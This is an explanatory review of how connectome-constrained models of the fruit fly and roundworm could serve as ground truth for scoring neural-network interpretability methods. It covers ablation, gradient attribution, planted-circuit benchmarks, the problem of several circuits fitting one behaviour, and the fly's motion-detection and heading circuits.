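# Fly and worm connectome models as ground truth for testing neural network interpretability methods

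## Background: wiring diagrams and methods for explaining networks

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. Its methods identify the roles that particular neurons, connections or patterns of activity play in the network. Checking these results requires a network whose workings are already understood, and there are few of those. Some researchers have therefore turned to networks copied from animals. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and biologists now have connectomes for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A modeller can use a connectome to build a connectome-constrained model, a simulated network that takes its connections from the animal and has assumed or fitted values for any unmeasured parameters.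 *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used flyvis, a connectome-constrained model of the fly's motion vision, to score several interpretability methods.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries signals, and a synapse is the site where one neuron signals to another. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) set out the usual picture, in which a neuron collects input through branches called dendrites and sends output along a branching fibre called the axon. In fly neurons, however, sending and receiving sites are mixed together along most of the branches, and a single sending site typically faces several receiving cells, as Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*.

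At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a substance called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more active (excitation) or less active (inhibition), depending on the transmitter and the receiving cell's receptors. For the fly, Dorkenwald and colleagues assume as a rule that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. Two neurons can also share an electrical synapse, or gap junction, through which current passes directly between them.

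Anatomists group neurons with similar shape and wiring into cell types. This matters most in the fly's optic lobes, the parts of the brain behind the eyes, where the same types recur from column to column across the visual field. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes* that a few hundred types cover the many thousands of neurons there. A modeller can therefore describe a very large circuit with a fairly short list of cell types.

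### What electron microscopy measures

Neuronal branches and synapses are too small to map with an ordinary light microscope, so biologists cut a brain into extremely thin slices, or shave layers off a block, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from image to image. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one such program, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell. People then correct the software's mistakes. This is the slow part, and it took about 33 person-years for the female fly brain.

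A connectome records which neurons contact which, and at how many synapses. It often also lists a transmitter for each neuron, which software predicts statistically from the microscope images. Dorkenwald and colleagues pool the predictions over all of a neuron's outgoing synapses and assign the neuron one transmitter, although some fly neurons are known to release more than one. The sign of a connection in a fly model therefore depends on two inferences, first from image to transmitter and then from transmitter to excitation or inhibition.

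The list of connections depends on how many synapses are required to count as one. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the female fly brain, of which 54.5 million join two reconstructed neurons. Most of the rest have a receiving side on a thin twig that nobody has yet attached to its cell. Missed synapses are the most common error, but false ones also occur, so Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only where at least five synapses run from one neuron to another, which leaves about 2.7 million connections. A companion study found a threshold of two more suitable for the optic lobes. Weak connections are less certain than strong ones, which should be counted under either threshold because an error at one synapse out of fifty changes little.

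The images do not show most of the properties that determine how a circuit behaves, including synaptic strength and each neuron's time constant (how quickly its activity rises and decays), excitability, and activity at any moment. A connection with many synapses is probably strong, other things being equal, but Kyllmann and Keesey warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights. Neuromodulators such as dopamine can change how a whole circuit responds without leaving a visible trace in its anatomy. The female fly map also omits gap junctions because its images were not sharp enough to identify them. A modeller has to supply all of this from elsewhere before the network can produce any activity.

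### The worm and fly maps

The worm's nervous system was mapped before the fly's. In *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) traced the worm's 302 neurons largely by hand on some 8,000 photographic prints. They sorted the neurons into 118 classes and described about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. They combined images from several animals, including a male for one stretch of the body, and justified this by noting that the structure varied little where their image series overlapped. They also cautioned that electron micrographs would not show the functional connections exactly, because some transmitters seem to act at a distance, where there is no synapse.

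For nearly four decades nobody had a comparable map of an adult fly. A connectome of the fly larva, with 3,000 neurons, appeared in 2023. In October 2024 Dorkenwald and colleagues published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, which a companion study sorted into more than 8,400 cell types. In June 2026 *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues) presented a single map of a female's brain and ventral nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord). It contains 155,916 neurons but lacks the outermost layer of the optic lobes.

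The largest fly map so far covers the complete central nervous system of a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has about 166,700 neurons in 11,710 cell types, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. Januszewski and Jain put the number of synaptic connections at 125 million. The map is more complete for neurons than for synapses. The study's preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reported that 98.9% of the neuronal nuclei detected belonged to a neuron that people had checked, but only 40.1% of synaptic connections had such a neuron at both ends.

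Each of these adult fly maps comes from one animal, but cell-type counts and strong connections in the female brain largely agreed with an earlier partial map of another fly. Exceptions include the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells and whose wiring differs a good deal between individuals.

### Artificial networks and the methods for explaining them

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. A positive weight works like excitation and a negative weight like inhibition. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Researchers with access to the network can read every weight, which they can't do with a connectome.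 Yet Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

A tiny network can show how the main methods work. Suppose unit A measures the brightness of the left half of an image, unit B measures the brightness of the right half, and the output is max(0, A − B), so A excites the output and B inhibits it. For one image, A = 5 and B = 2, so the output is 3.

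**Ablation** removes a component's signal and records what happens to the output. Setting A to zero cuts the output from 3 to 0, and setting B to zero raises it from 3 to 5. Researchers can also replace a signal with its average value over other inputs. If B averages 3, this replacement lowers the output from 3 to 2, so B seems to lower the output under the first method and raise it under the second. Both results are correct, because setting B to zero measures the effect of silencing it, while averaging measures the effect of removing its information about this particular image.

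**Activation patching** copies activity from one run of the network into another. A second image, equally bright on both sides, gives A = 4, B = 4 and an output of 0. Copying B's value from the second run into the first gives max(0, 5 − 4) = 1, a drop of 2. Copying A's value instead gives max(0, 4 − 2) = 2, a drop of 1. The two images differ by 3 in output, and patching attributes two thirds of that difference to B.

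Both methods need a fresh run for every component they test, which becomes expensive in a network with millions of connections. **Gradient-based attribution** estimates the effects instead. A gradient is a slope: it gives the change in output for a very small change in one component, and a single backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all components together. Multiplying each slope by the size of the intended change gives the estimate:

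estimated effect = slope × (replacement value − actual value)

For B, the slope is −1 and replacing 2 with 0 is a change of −2, so the estimate is a rise of 2, which is correct. For A, the slope is 1 and the change is −5, so the estimate is a fall of 5. The real fall is 3, because the output cannot go below zero and the slope at the starting point does not reflect that limit. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at many points between the replacement and the actual value. As A goes from 0 to 5 with B fixed, the slope is 0 until A reaches 2 and 1 after that, so the average is 0.6. Multiplying this by 5 gives the correct fall of 3, but the method takes more computation.

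**Automated circuit discovery** looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that is said to produce a given behaviour. A simple version ablates the connections one by one and discards each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. If the example had a third unit that contributed 0.1 to the output, a search with zero ablation and a threshold of 0.5 would discard that unit and keep A and B. Redundancy complicates the search. If the network held an exact duplicate of A, and the output used whichever of the two was larger, removing either one alone would change nothing. The search would discard the copy it tested first and keep the other, so testing in the opposite order would yield a different circuit that reproduces the output just as well.

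All four methods so far take the units as given, and single units are often a poor choice. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons in both artificial and biological networks respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern spread over several of them. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first in order to separate these patterns. It converts the activity *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list:

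*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Training chooses *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of *f* to zero, with λ setting how strongly, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one feature. For example, suppose an image network has two neurons, and cats activate the first, cars activate the second, and boats activate both equally. When both are equally active, the picture might show a boat, or a cat next to a car. An autoencoder with one entry for each pattern will represent this activity as a boat, because one active entry incurs a smaller penalty than two. That is a sensible guess if pictures of cats with cars are rare, but it comes from the penalty and gives no information about how the network later uses the activity.

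### The missing answer key

Each of these procedures always returns a result, such as a number from ablation or a list of features from an autoencoder, even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. A simple classifier could still use the network's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, to some degree, whether a review was favourable. Random weights preserve traces of the input, so the classifier could do this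 even though the network had never learned to compute anything about sentiment. The paper also collects reports that attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery produce plausible-looking explanations of random networks.

Running a method on a randomised copy of the network catches some of these false findings, though the paper calls this a low bar. Errors are harder to catch in a trained network, because it does contain a mechanism and a wrong account of that mechanism can look plausible. Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate step, after breaking a network into parts and describing what the parts do. Anyone can validate an explanation of the three-unit example by hand. For a language model with billions of weights, a researcher can check whether an explanation predicts the results of further interventions, or whether two methods agree. But several incompatible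 explanations may pass the first check, two methods may share the same error, and for most networks nobody knows the correct explanation to compare them with.

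## What counts as ground truth for an explanation

Researchers use "ground truth" for at least five different things: a mechanism deliberately built into a network (a planted circuit), the measured effects of intervening on the network's components, the network's wiring, its recorded activity, and the algorithm it carries out. A connectome supplies the wiring, and a simulation based on it adds activity and interventions. Most interpretability methods are meant to find the algorithm, which can remain in dispute even when everything else is known.

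### Five kinds of knowledge about one small network

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and two units between them and the output:

P = max(0, x + y)

Q = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = max(0, P − 2Q)

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive or, or XOR.

| x, y | P | Q | Output | Output with Q silenced | Output with Q's connection at half strength |
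|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A wiring diagram of this network would show both inputs exciting P and Q, P exciting the output, and Q inhibiting it. Halving the strength of Q's connection to the output would not change the diagram, because a connectome leaves out synaptic strength, among other things. But the network would then compute ordinary "or", as the last column shows.

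Recorded activity doesn't determine the wiring either. Suppose Q received its signal from P instead of the inputs, with Q = max(0, P − 1). Its activity over the four inputs would still be 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a complete recording of every unit fits two different diagrams. Silencing P or Q doesn't distinguish them, because under both diagrams the output is always 0 without P, and 0, 1, 1 and 2 without Q. Holding P at 1 while both inputs are on does distinguish them, because the output is then 0 under the original wiring and 1 under the alternative. An "exhaustive" set of interventions is therefore exhaustive only for a particular list of changes and a particular measured outcome.

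Someone who knows every weight can still describe the algorithm in two ways. In the first, P detects that at least one input is on, Q detects that both are, and the output is on when P's condition holds but Q's does not. In the second, the network adds two binary digits: P counts the inputs that are on, Q is the carry, and the output is the digit that remains. Both descriptions give the correct output for all four inputs, but they differ on whether P's values of 1 and 2 mean the same thing. If an engineer had built the network as an adder, the adding description would be the planted one, and a benchmark that used it as the answer key would mark the other wrong.

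Neuroscientists often sort such statements with David Marr's scheme, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) applies to proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer. The scheme separates the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and its physical implementation. XOR is the problem here, the two descriptions are rival algorithms, and a connectome covers part of the implementation.

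### Truth about the model and truth about the animal

Connectome-constrained models raise a further difficulty because a claim about "the circuit" may refer to the simulation or to the living animal. Anyone can silence a cell type in flyvis and rerun the model to see what happens, but only an experiment on flies can show what happens in the fly, and the results can differ. For example, real flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps. When Dhawan showed this pattern in both orientations to the 50 versions of flyvis, none met the criterion for a fly-like response to both.

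To score an interpretability method, a researcher needs to know only how the model works, because the method analysed the model. If flyvis uses a mechanism that the fly does not, a method is correct to report it. But a benchmark that relies only on this kind of truth could use any small network. The advantage of flies and worms is that biologists have studied some of their circuits for decades, though those findings can be used to check explanations of a model only where the model works as the animal does.

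### Neuroscience methods on a chip and on artificial networks

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a well-known precedent for checking methods on a system with a known design. It applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours. They already knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses its arithmetic unit and registers (small stores for numbers) to carry it out.

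In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were needed for only one game, but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders and aren't specific to that game. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it.

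Other methods were partly right. Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall. It also wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six signals picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. None of the methods recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

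Jonas and Kording point out that starting a game uses many functions at once, and that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. They compared each result with the textbook account by judgement, without a numerical score, so their study gives good reason to doubt the methods but cannot rank them. The most important finding for connectome models is that they could not derive the algorithm even from complete wiring, complete activity and the effect of removing each transistor individually.

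Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using artificial networks as the test bed instead, because they resemble brains more than a processor does and researchers can record and change every unit in them. Testing interpretability methods on fly models reverses this proposal by using a network derived from biology to check tools intended for artificial ones.

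The two proposals also differ on the value of knowing the right answer in advance. Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing a trained network's algorithm, because analysts who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and hand-made test cases favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. Lindsay proposes that researchers use a method to form a hypothesis, then judge the method by whether new experiments on the network confirm the hypothesis. This guards against hindsight, but it can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same results. For the XOR network, the "or" description and the adding description would both fit the results of every silencing experiment if the experimenter recorded only whether the output was on or off.

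### Benchmarks with planted circuits

Interpretability researchers have mostly preferred to build test networks whose correct explanation is known in advance. These networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols). Its main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, and MLPs, which transform the information at each position.

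Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer without training. One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each position with 1 if its token is x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the network, so a researcher can look up exactly where the mechanism is and check an interpretability method's output against it.

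This tidiness is also the main objection to such networks. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not be realistic, though training could in principle produce the same weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object more strongly in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations are zero and that there is no superposition. A method could do well on such a network by exploiting properties that trained networks lack.

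Gupta and colleagues trained 86 transformers to follow planted circuits, nearly all based on Tracr programs. During training, they ran each program on one input but gave one of its variables the value it would have on another input. They made the matching swap in the corresponding transformer and penalised any difference between the two outputs. In an earlier version of this procedure, components outside the planted circuit could still contribute to the output. To prevent this, they also swapped the activity of those components and penalised any effect on the output. The trained weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

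Gupta and colleagues then compared several automated methods for finding the planted circuit. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and tests the effect, was the most accurate. A gradient-based method with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while the simpler version without integrated gradients did poorly. They noticed that the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of the special training. If so, the simpler method's low score partly reflects how they planted the circuits, and the method might do better on a normally trained network.

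The planted circuits hold as ground truth under some interventions but not others. Gupta and colleagues found almost no effect when they replaced the activity of components outside the planted circuit with activity from other inputs, as in training, or with average activity. Setting the activity to zero, called zero ablation, did have an effect for some of these components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

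Planting is impractical for a large language model, so other benchmarks measure something easier. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, cover four tasks and five models, four of them language models trained in the usual way. In one task the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Nobody knows the true circuits in these four models, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, the extent to which a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated:

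faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* measures how much higher the network scores one answer than another, and "nothing" means every component is ablated. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is 0.75. A value of 1 means the difference is as large in the circuit as in the whole model.

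The fifth model has a planted circuit for the same name task, so Mueller and colleagues could score methods by whether they rank the planted connections above the others. A score of 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The best gradient-based method scored 0.81. Gradient-based methods approximate the effect of replacing each connection's signal. Measuring that effect exactly scored only 0.28, although the same procedure gave the best result on the language model GPT-2 by the faithfulness measure. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran the exact procedure on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. Two of the five kinds of ground truth therefore disagreed here. The exact procedure would get a perfect score if exact single-connection effects were the answer key, but it scored below chance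 against the planted circuit.

Another part of *MIB* tests whether methods can locate a particular variable inside a network. For addition, Mueller and colleagues assume that a language model carries the one, as people do on paper. The method they rate best overall found a location in Meta's Llama 3.1 that behaved like the assumed variable in 65% of tests. The method may have caused the failures in the other 35%, or the model may add in some other way. A planted circuit would remove this ambiguity because researchers would know how the model adds.

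*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on *MIB* improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and by dropping components whose effects were unstable. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether AI agents could work out what components do once a method has found them. They labelled the roles of 163 components in 84 of the InterpBench networks and asked the agents to identify those roles by experiment. The best agent chose the correct category out of five broad ones for 79% of components. The agents had more trouble describing the roles in writing, where the highest average score was 0.59 out of 1.

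Khan and colleagues left out the two networks for the name task because the agents might remember the published circuit. Lindsay has the same worry about analysts who know the answer, and it applies especially to flies. The literature on how flies detect motion is large, so an agent that "discovers" the textbook mechanism in flyvis may have recalled it from its training data.

### Four premises for fly and worm models

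Connectome models seem to avoid the main weakness of planted circuits, because no interpretability researcher designed the wiring. Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should be the *Drosophila* of their field, a standard subject that many groups study in depth. They want it to be open, runnable with little compute, representative of many other systems, reproducible from its training data, and available in several versions trained from different random starts. flyvis is public and has 50 versions, but it does less well on reproducibility. Dhawan could not establish from the released files which video sequences its developers had held back from training.

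The case for using fly and worm models as verified tests depends on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. *Researchers know how the circuit works.* A connectome omits synaptic strengths and much else, so for most circuits they know the wiring and only part of how it operates.
2. *They know it by means other than the method under test.* Much of the evidence comes from silencing cells, in animals or in models, and ablation is the same operation.
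3. *The knowledge is specific enough that a wrong explanation scores worse than a right one.* Several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well.
4. *Success on these circuits tells us something about AI networks.* A method may work on a small network with labelled cell types and fail on a language model that has billions of weights and no such labels.

The sections that follow test these premises against the evidence. The third is a problem for every benchmark, including those with planted circuits.

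### When several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how serious the problem is by using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit within it with the rest of the network removed. 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to read each unit in those 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activity. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

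They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for groups of units that matched each algorithm's variables. To test a match, they swapped in values from other inputs and checked whether the units behaved as the variables would. Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of test in training. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 places where one or the other fitted.

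As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

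Many of the 85 circuits may be close variants, because two circuits count as different even if one only adds a single connection that has no effect. The networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, though they want to see a reason why. But the two XOR algorithms are not close variants, and both passed a standard intervention test. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments.

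When several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, a benchmark that counts only one as correct will penalise a method that finds another. But if the benchmark accepts any explanation that reproduces the behaviour, it can't distinguish between the competing explanations.

Faithfulness scores can even rank the worse of two circuits higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size, some of which they made by swapping components in and out of known circuits. They counted a circuit as better if it matched the full model's answers more often on new inputs, with activity outside the circuit replaced by activity from other inputs. Among circuits that four discovery methods had found in language models, a standard faithfulness score computed on separate inputs ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs.

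The errors were often much larger when the faithfulness score relied on zero ablation. On one InterpBench network, the worse circuit scored higher than the planted one in 72% of comparisons, and on average the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often. This fits the earlier finding that planted circuits in this collection are not fully faithful under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues attribute much of the error to the way ablation changes the inputs that the remaining components receive. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96.

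A benchmark can avoid part of this difficulty by testing only whether a method predicts how the output changes when a given connection is set to zero. That change has a single, measurable value, so wrong answers are easy to detect. Dhawan used these values for every connection class in flyvis as the answer key. But in the XOR network, a method could predict the effect of every silencing experiment correctly and still be wrong about whether Q receives its signal from the inputs or from P.

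## Fly circuits known from experiments, and the models built on them

Motion detection is among the best-understood computations in the fly's brain. Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed an algorithm for it in 1956, after studying how beetles turn. Since about 2010, researchers have used genetic tools to record from the fly's motion-detecting cells and to silence them one type at a time. This evidence comes from living animals, so it could be used to check explanations of flyvis, provided that the model works as the fly does.

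### How the circuit detects motion

A photoreceptor, the light-sensitive cell at the start of the pathway, responds to brightness at one point in the visual field, so its response is the same whether a passing bar moves left or right. According to Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, a circuit needs three things to recover the direction: signals from at least two neighbouring points, a delay on one of the signals, and a way of combining them other than simple addition.

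Suppose a bright spot takes 50 milliseconds to travel from point A to point B, and a detector delays A's signal by 50 milliseconds before multiplying it by B's. When the spot moves from A to B, the two signals arrive together and the product is 1 × 1 = 1. When it moves from B to A, B's signal is over before A's delayed signal arrives, and the product is 0. Adding the signals instead would not distinguish the two directions, because the total over time would be the same for both.

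Hassenstein and Reichardt's model multiplies in this way to amplify the response to motion in the cell's preferred direction. It then subtracts the output of a mirror-image detector, so that motion in the opposite direction, called the null direction, gives a negative result. Barlow and Levick, who studied the rabbit's retina, proposed a veto instead. Their detector delays the signal from the opposite side and uses it to cancel the response to motion in the null direction.

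In the fly, the signal soon splits into two pathways. One carries increases in brightness through a cell type called L1 to T4 cells. The other carries decreases, mainly through L2, to T5 cells. T4 and T5 cells each have four subtypes, one for each direction of motion (forward, backward, up or down). The optic lobe repeats this arrangement in every column, the group of cells that serves one point in the visual field.

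A T4 cell collects input from several neighbouring columns. For the subtype that prefers upward motion, a rising bright edge reaches three groups of input cells in turn:

1. *Mi9*, at the bottom, is active in the dark and inhibits T4. Light switches it off, which lifts the inhibition.
2. *Mi1 and Tm3*, in the middle, excite T4 quickly and briefly.
3. *Mi4, C3 and CT1*, at the top, inhibit T4. Mi4's response is slow and lasts as long as the light does.

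A rising edge thus removes one source of inhibition, then delivers the excitation, and then triggers the remaining inhibition. A falling edge triggers Mi4 first, so the excitation arrives during inhibition and has little effect.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, worked out how switching off Mi9 can amplify the excitation from Mi1 and Tm3. Inhibition of this kind opens channels through which current leaks out of the cell, so it divides the response instead of subtracting from it. In a simplified form, with excitation *e*, inhibition *i* and a constant leak of 1:

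voltage = *e* / (1 + *e* + *i*)

With *e* = 1 and *i* = 3, the voltage is 0.2. Removing the inhibition without any excitation gives 0. Removing it with *e* = 1 gives 1/2 = 0.5, which is more than the two separate effects added together. The cell therefore approximates multiplication using only ordinary synapses.

Groschner and colleagues recorded the voltages of T4 cells and five types of input cell in living flies. As the explanation requires, T4's electrical resistance rose to about 147% of its initial value just before the cell responded to a bright edge moving in its preferred direction. They then genetically removed the receptor through which glutamate, Mi9's transmitter, acts on T4. Normal T4 cells responded at 73% of full strength to an edge moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction. The altered cells responded at 90%, so they were less precisely tuned to direction. Flies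 without the receptor in T4 and T5 turned too much in response to moving bright edges but normally in response to dark ones.

The inputs to T5 cells have a similar layout, with Tm9 on the side that preferred motion reaches first, Tm1, Tm2 and Tm4 in the middle, and CT1 on the far side. But Tm9 excites T5, so T5 cannot use the mechanism that Groschner and colleagues found in T4.

T4 and T5 cells pass their signals to large neurons called tangential cells, which combine motion signals from much of the visual field. T4 and T5 excite the tangential cells that prefer the same direction and, through intermediate cells, inhibit those that prefer the opposite direction. The fly therefore performs the subtraction in Hassenstein and Reichardt's model, but at a later stage than they supposed.

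### What recordings and silencing established

Most of the recordings use a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. The recordings showed that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. None of the input cells that researchers have recorded is selective for direction, so this selectivity first appears in T4 and T5.

Borst and colleagues review experiments that silenced T4 and T5 cells. Blocking the output of both cell types abolished the tangential cells' response to motion. The flies also stopped turning with a moving pattern and lost their landing and avoidance responses to approaching objects. Blocking T4 alone removed the responses to bright edges, and blocking T5 alone removed those to dark edges.

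These results are more informative than Jonas and Kording's transistor removals, where a transistor needed for only one game could still have a general function. Recordings show that T4 and T5 cells each carry a particular signal, and silencing either type removes exactly the behavioural responses that depend on its signal.

The evidence on T4's individual inputs is less consistent. Blocking Mi1 abolished almost all responses to bright edges, and blocking Tm3 mainly affected responses to fast-moving ones. But blocking Mi4 or Mi9 reportedly had no effect on the flies' directional behaviour, even though both are central to the explanation above. Borst and colleagues caution that the block in such experiments may have been incomplete, that the experimenter may have chosen a stimulus for which the cell doesn't matter, and that the input cells connect to one another, which makes the effect of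 removing one hard to predict. Ablating a cell in a simulated network avoids the first problem but not the other two.

Cells outside the standard account also affect direction selectivity. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* reported in 2026 that blocking either of two feedback cell types, C2 and C3, made T4 less selective for direction, and blocking both had a larger effect. In T5, blocking C2 reduced selectivity but blocking C3 alone did not. Borst and colleagues' list of cells that directly contact T4 does not include C2.

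### The dispute over amplification and suppression

Biologists still disagree about which of the two classic mechanisms the cells use. In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016) stimulated neighbouring columns one after another through a telescope while recording calcium in single T4 cells. On one side of the cell's receptive field (the area of the visual field that affects it), the response to the sequence was larger than the sum of the responses to each column alone, and on the other side it was smaller. They concluded that T4 cells use both amplification and suppression. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* extended this result to all four subtypes of T4 and T5.

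Voltage recordings gave different results. Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019), in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, found suppression but no amplification in T5, as they had earlier in T4. A third group compared voltage and calcium and found neither suppression nor amplification in the voltage. These findings may be compatible, because calcium can rise disproportionately when voltage rises, so the amplification could occur in the conversion from voltage to calcium.

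Later experiments by Groschner and colleagues support a multiplication-like step in T4's voltage. But the glutamate receptor sharpened tuning mainly by weakening responses to non-preferred directions, so whether its effect counts as amplification depends on which responses are compared.

Researchers know the wiring of the fly's motion-detection circuit and have measured the responses of most of its important cells. They also know in outline how it works. It compares brightness at neighbouring points after different delays, separately for bright and dark edges. They don't agree on the exact operation inside the T4 and T5 cells. A benchmark could reasonably test whether an interpretability method can identify which cells first carry information about direction, but it couldn't score a claim that T5 amplifies its input, because that question isn't settled.

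### The heading circuit

Another fly circuit tracks the direction the animal is facing. Its main neurons, called EPG or compass neurons, are arranged around a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged these neurons in flies walking on a ball. They found a single peak of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned. The peak followed visual landmarks, and in darkness it continued to track the fly's turns, although errors built up.

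The circuit has to hold the peak in place and move it when the fly turns. Active neurons hold it in place by supporting their neighbours on the ring, while inhibition suppresses activity elsewhere, so only one peak remains. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this in 2017 by using light to create a peak at another position. The original peak disappeared, and the circuit maintained the artificial one.

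Two groups of cells called PEN neurons move the peak. Both receive the compass signal and send it back to the ring displaced by a small step, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Suppose the ring has eight positions and the peak is at position 3. While the fly walks straight, the two groups excite positions 2 and 4 equally and the peak stays where it is. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active. If it is the group that excites position 4, the extra excitation moves the peak towards 4. The longer and faster the fly turns, the further the peak travels, so its position reflects the sum of the fly's turns.

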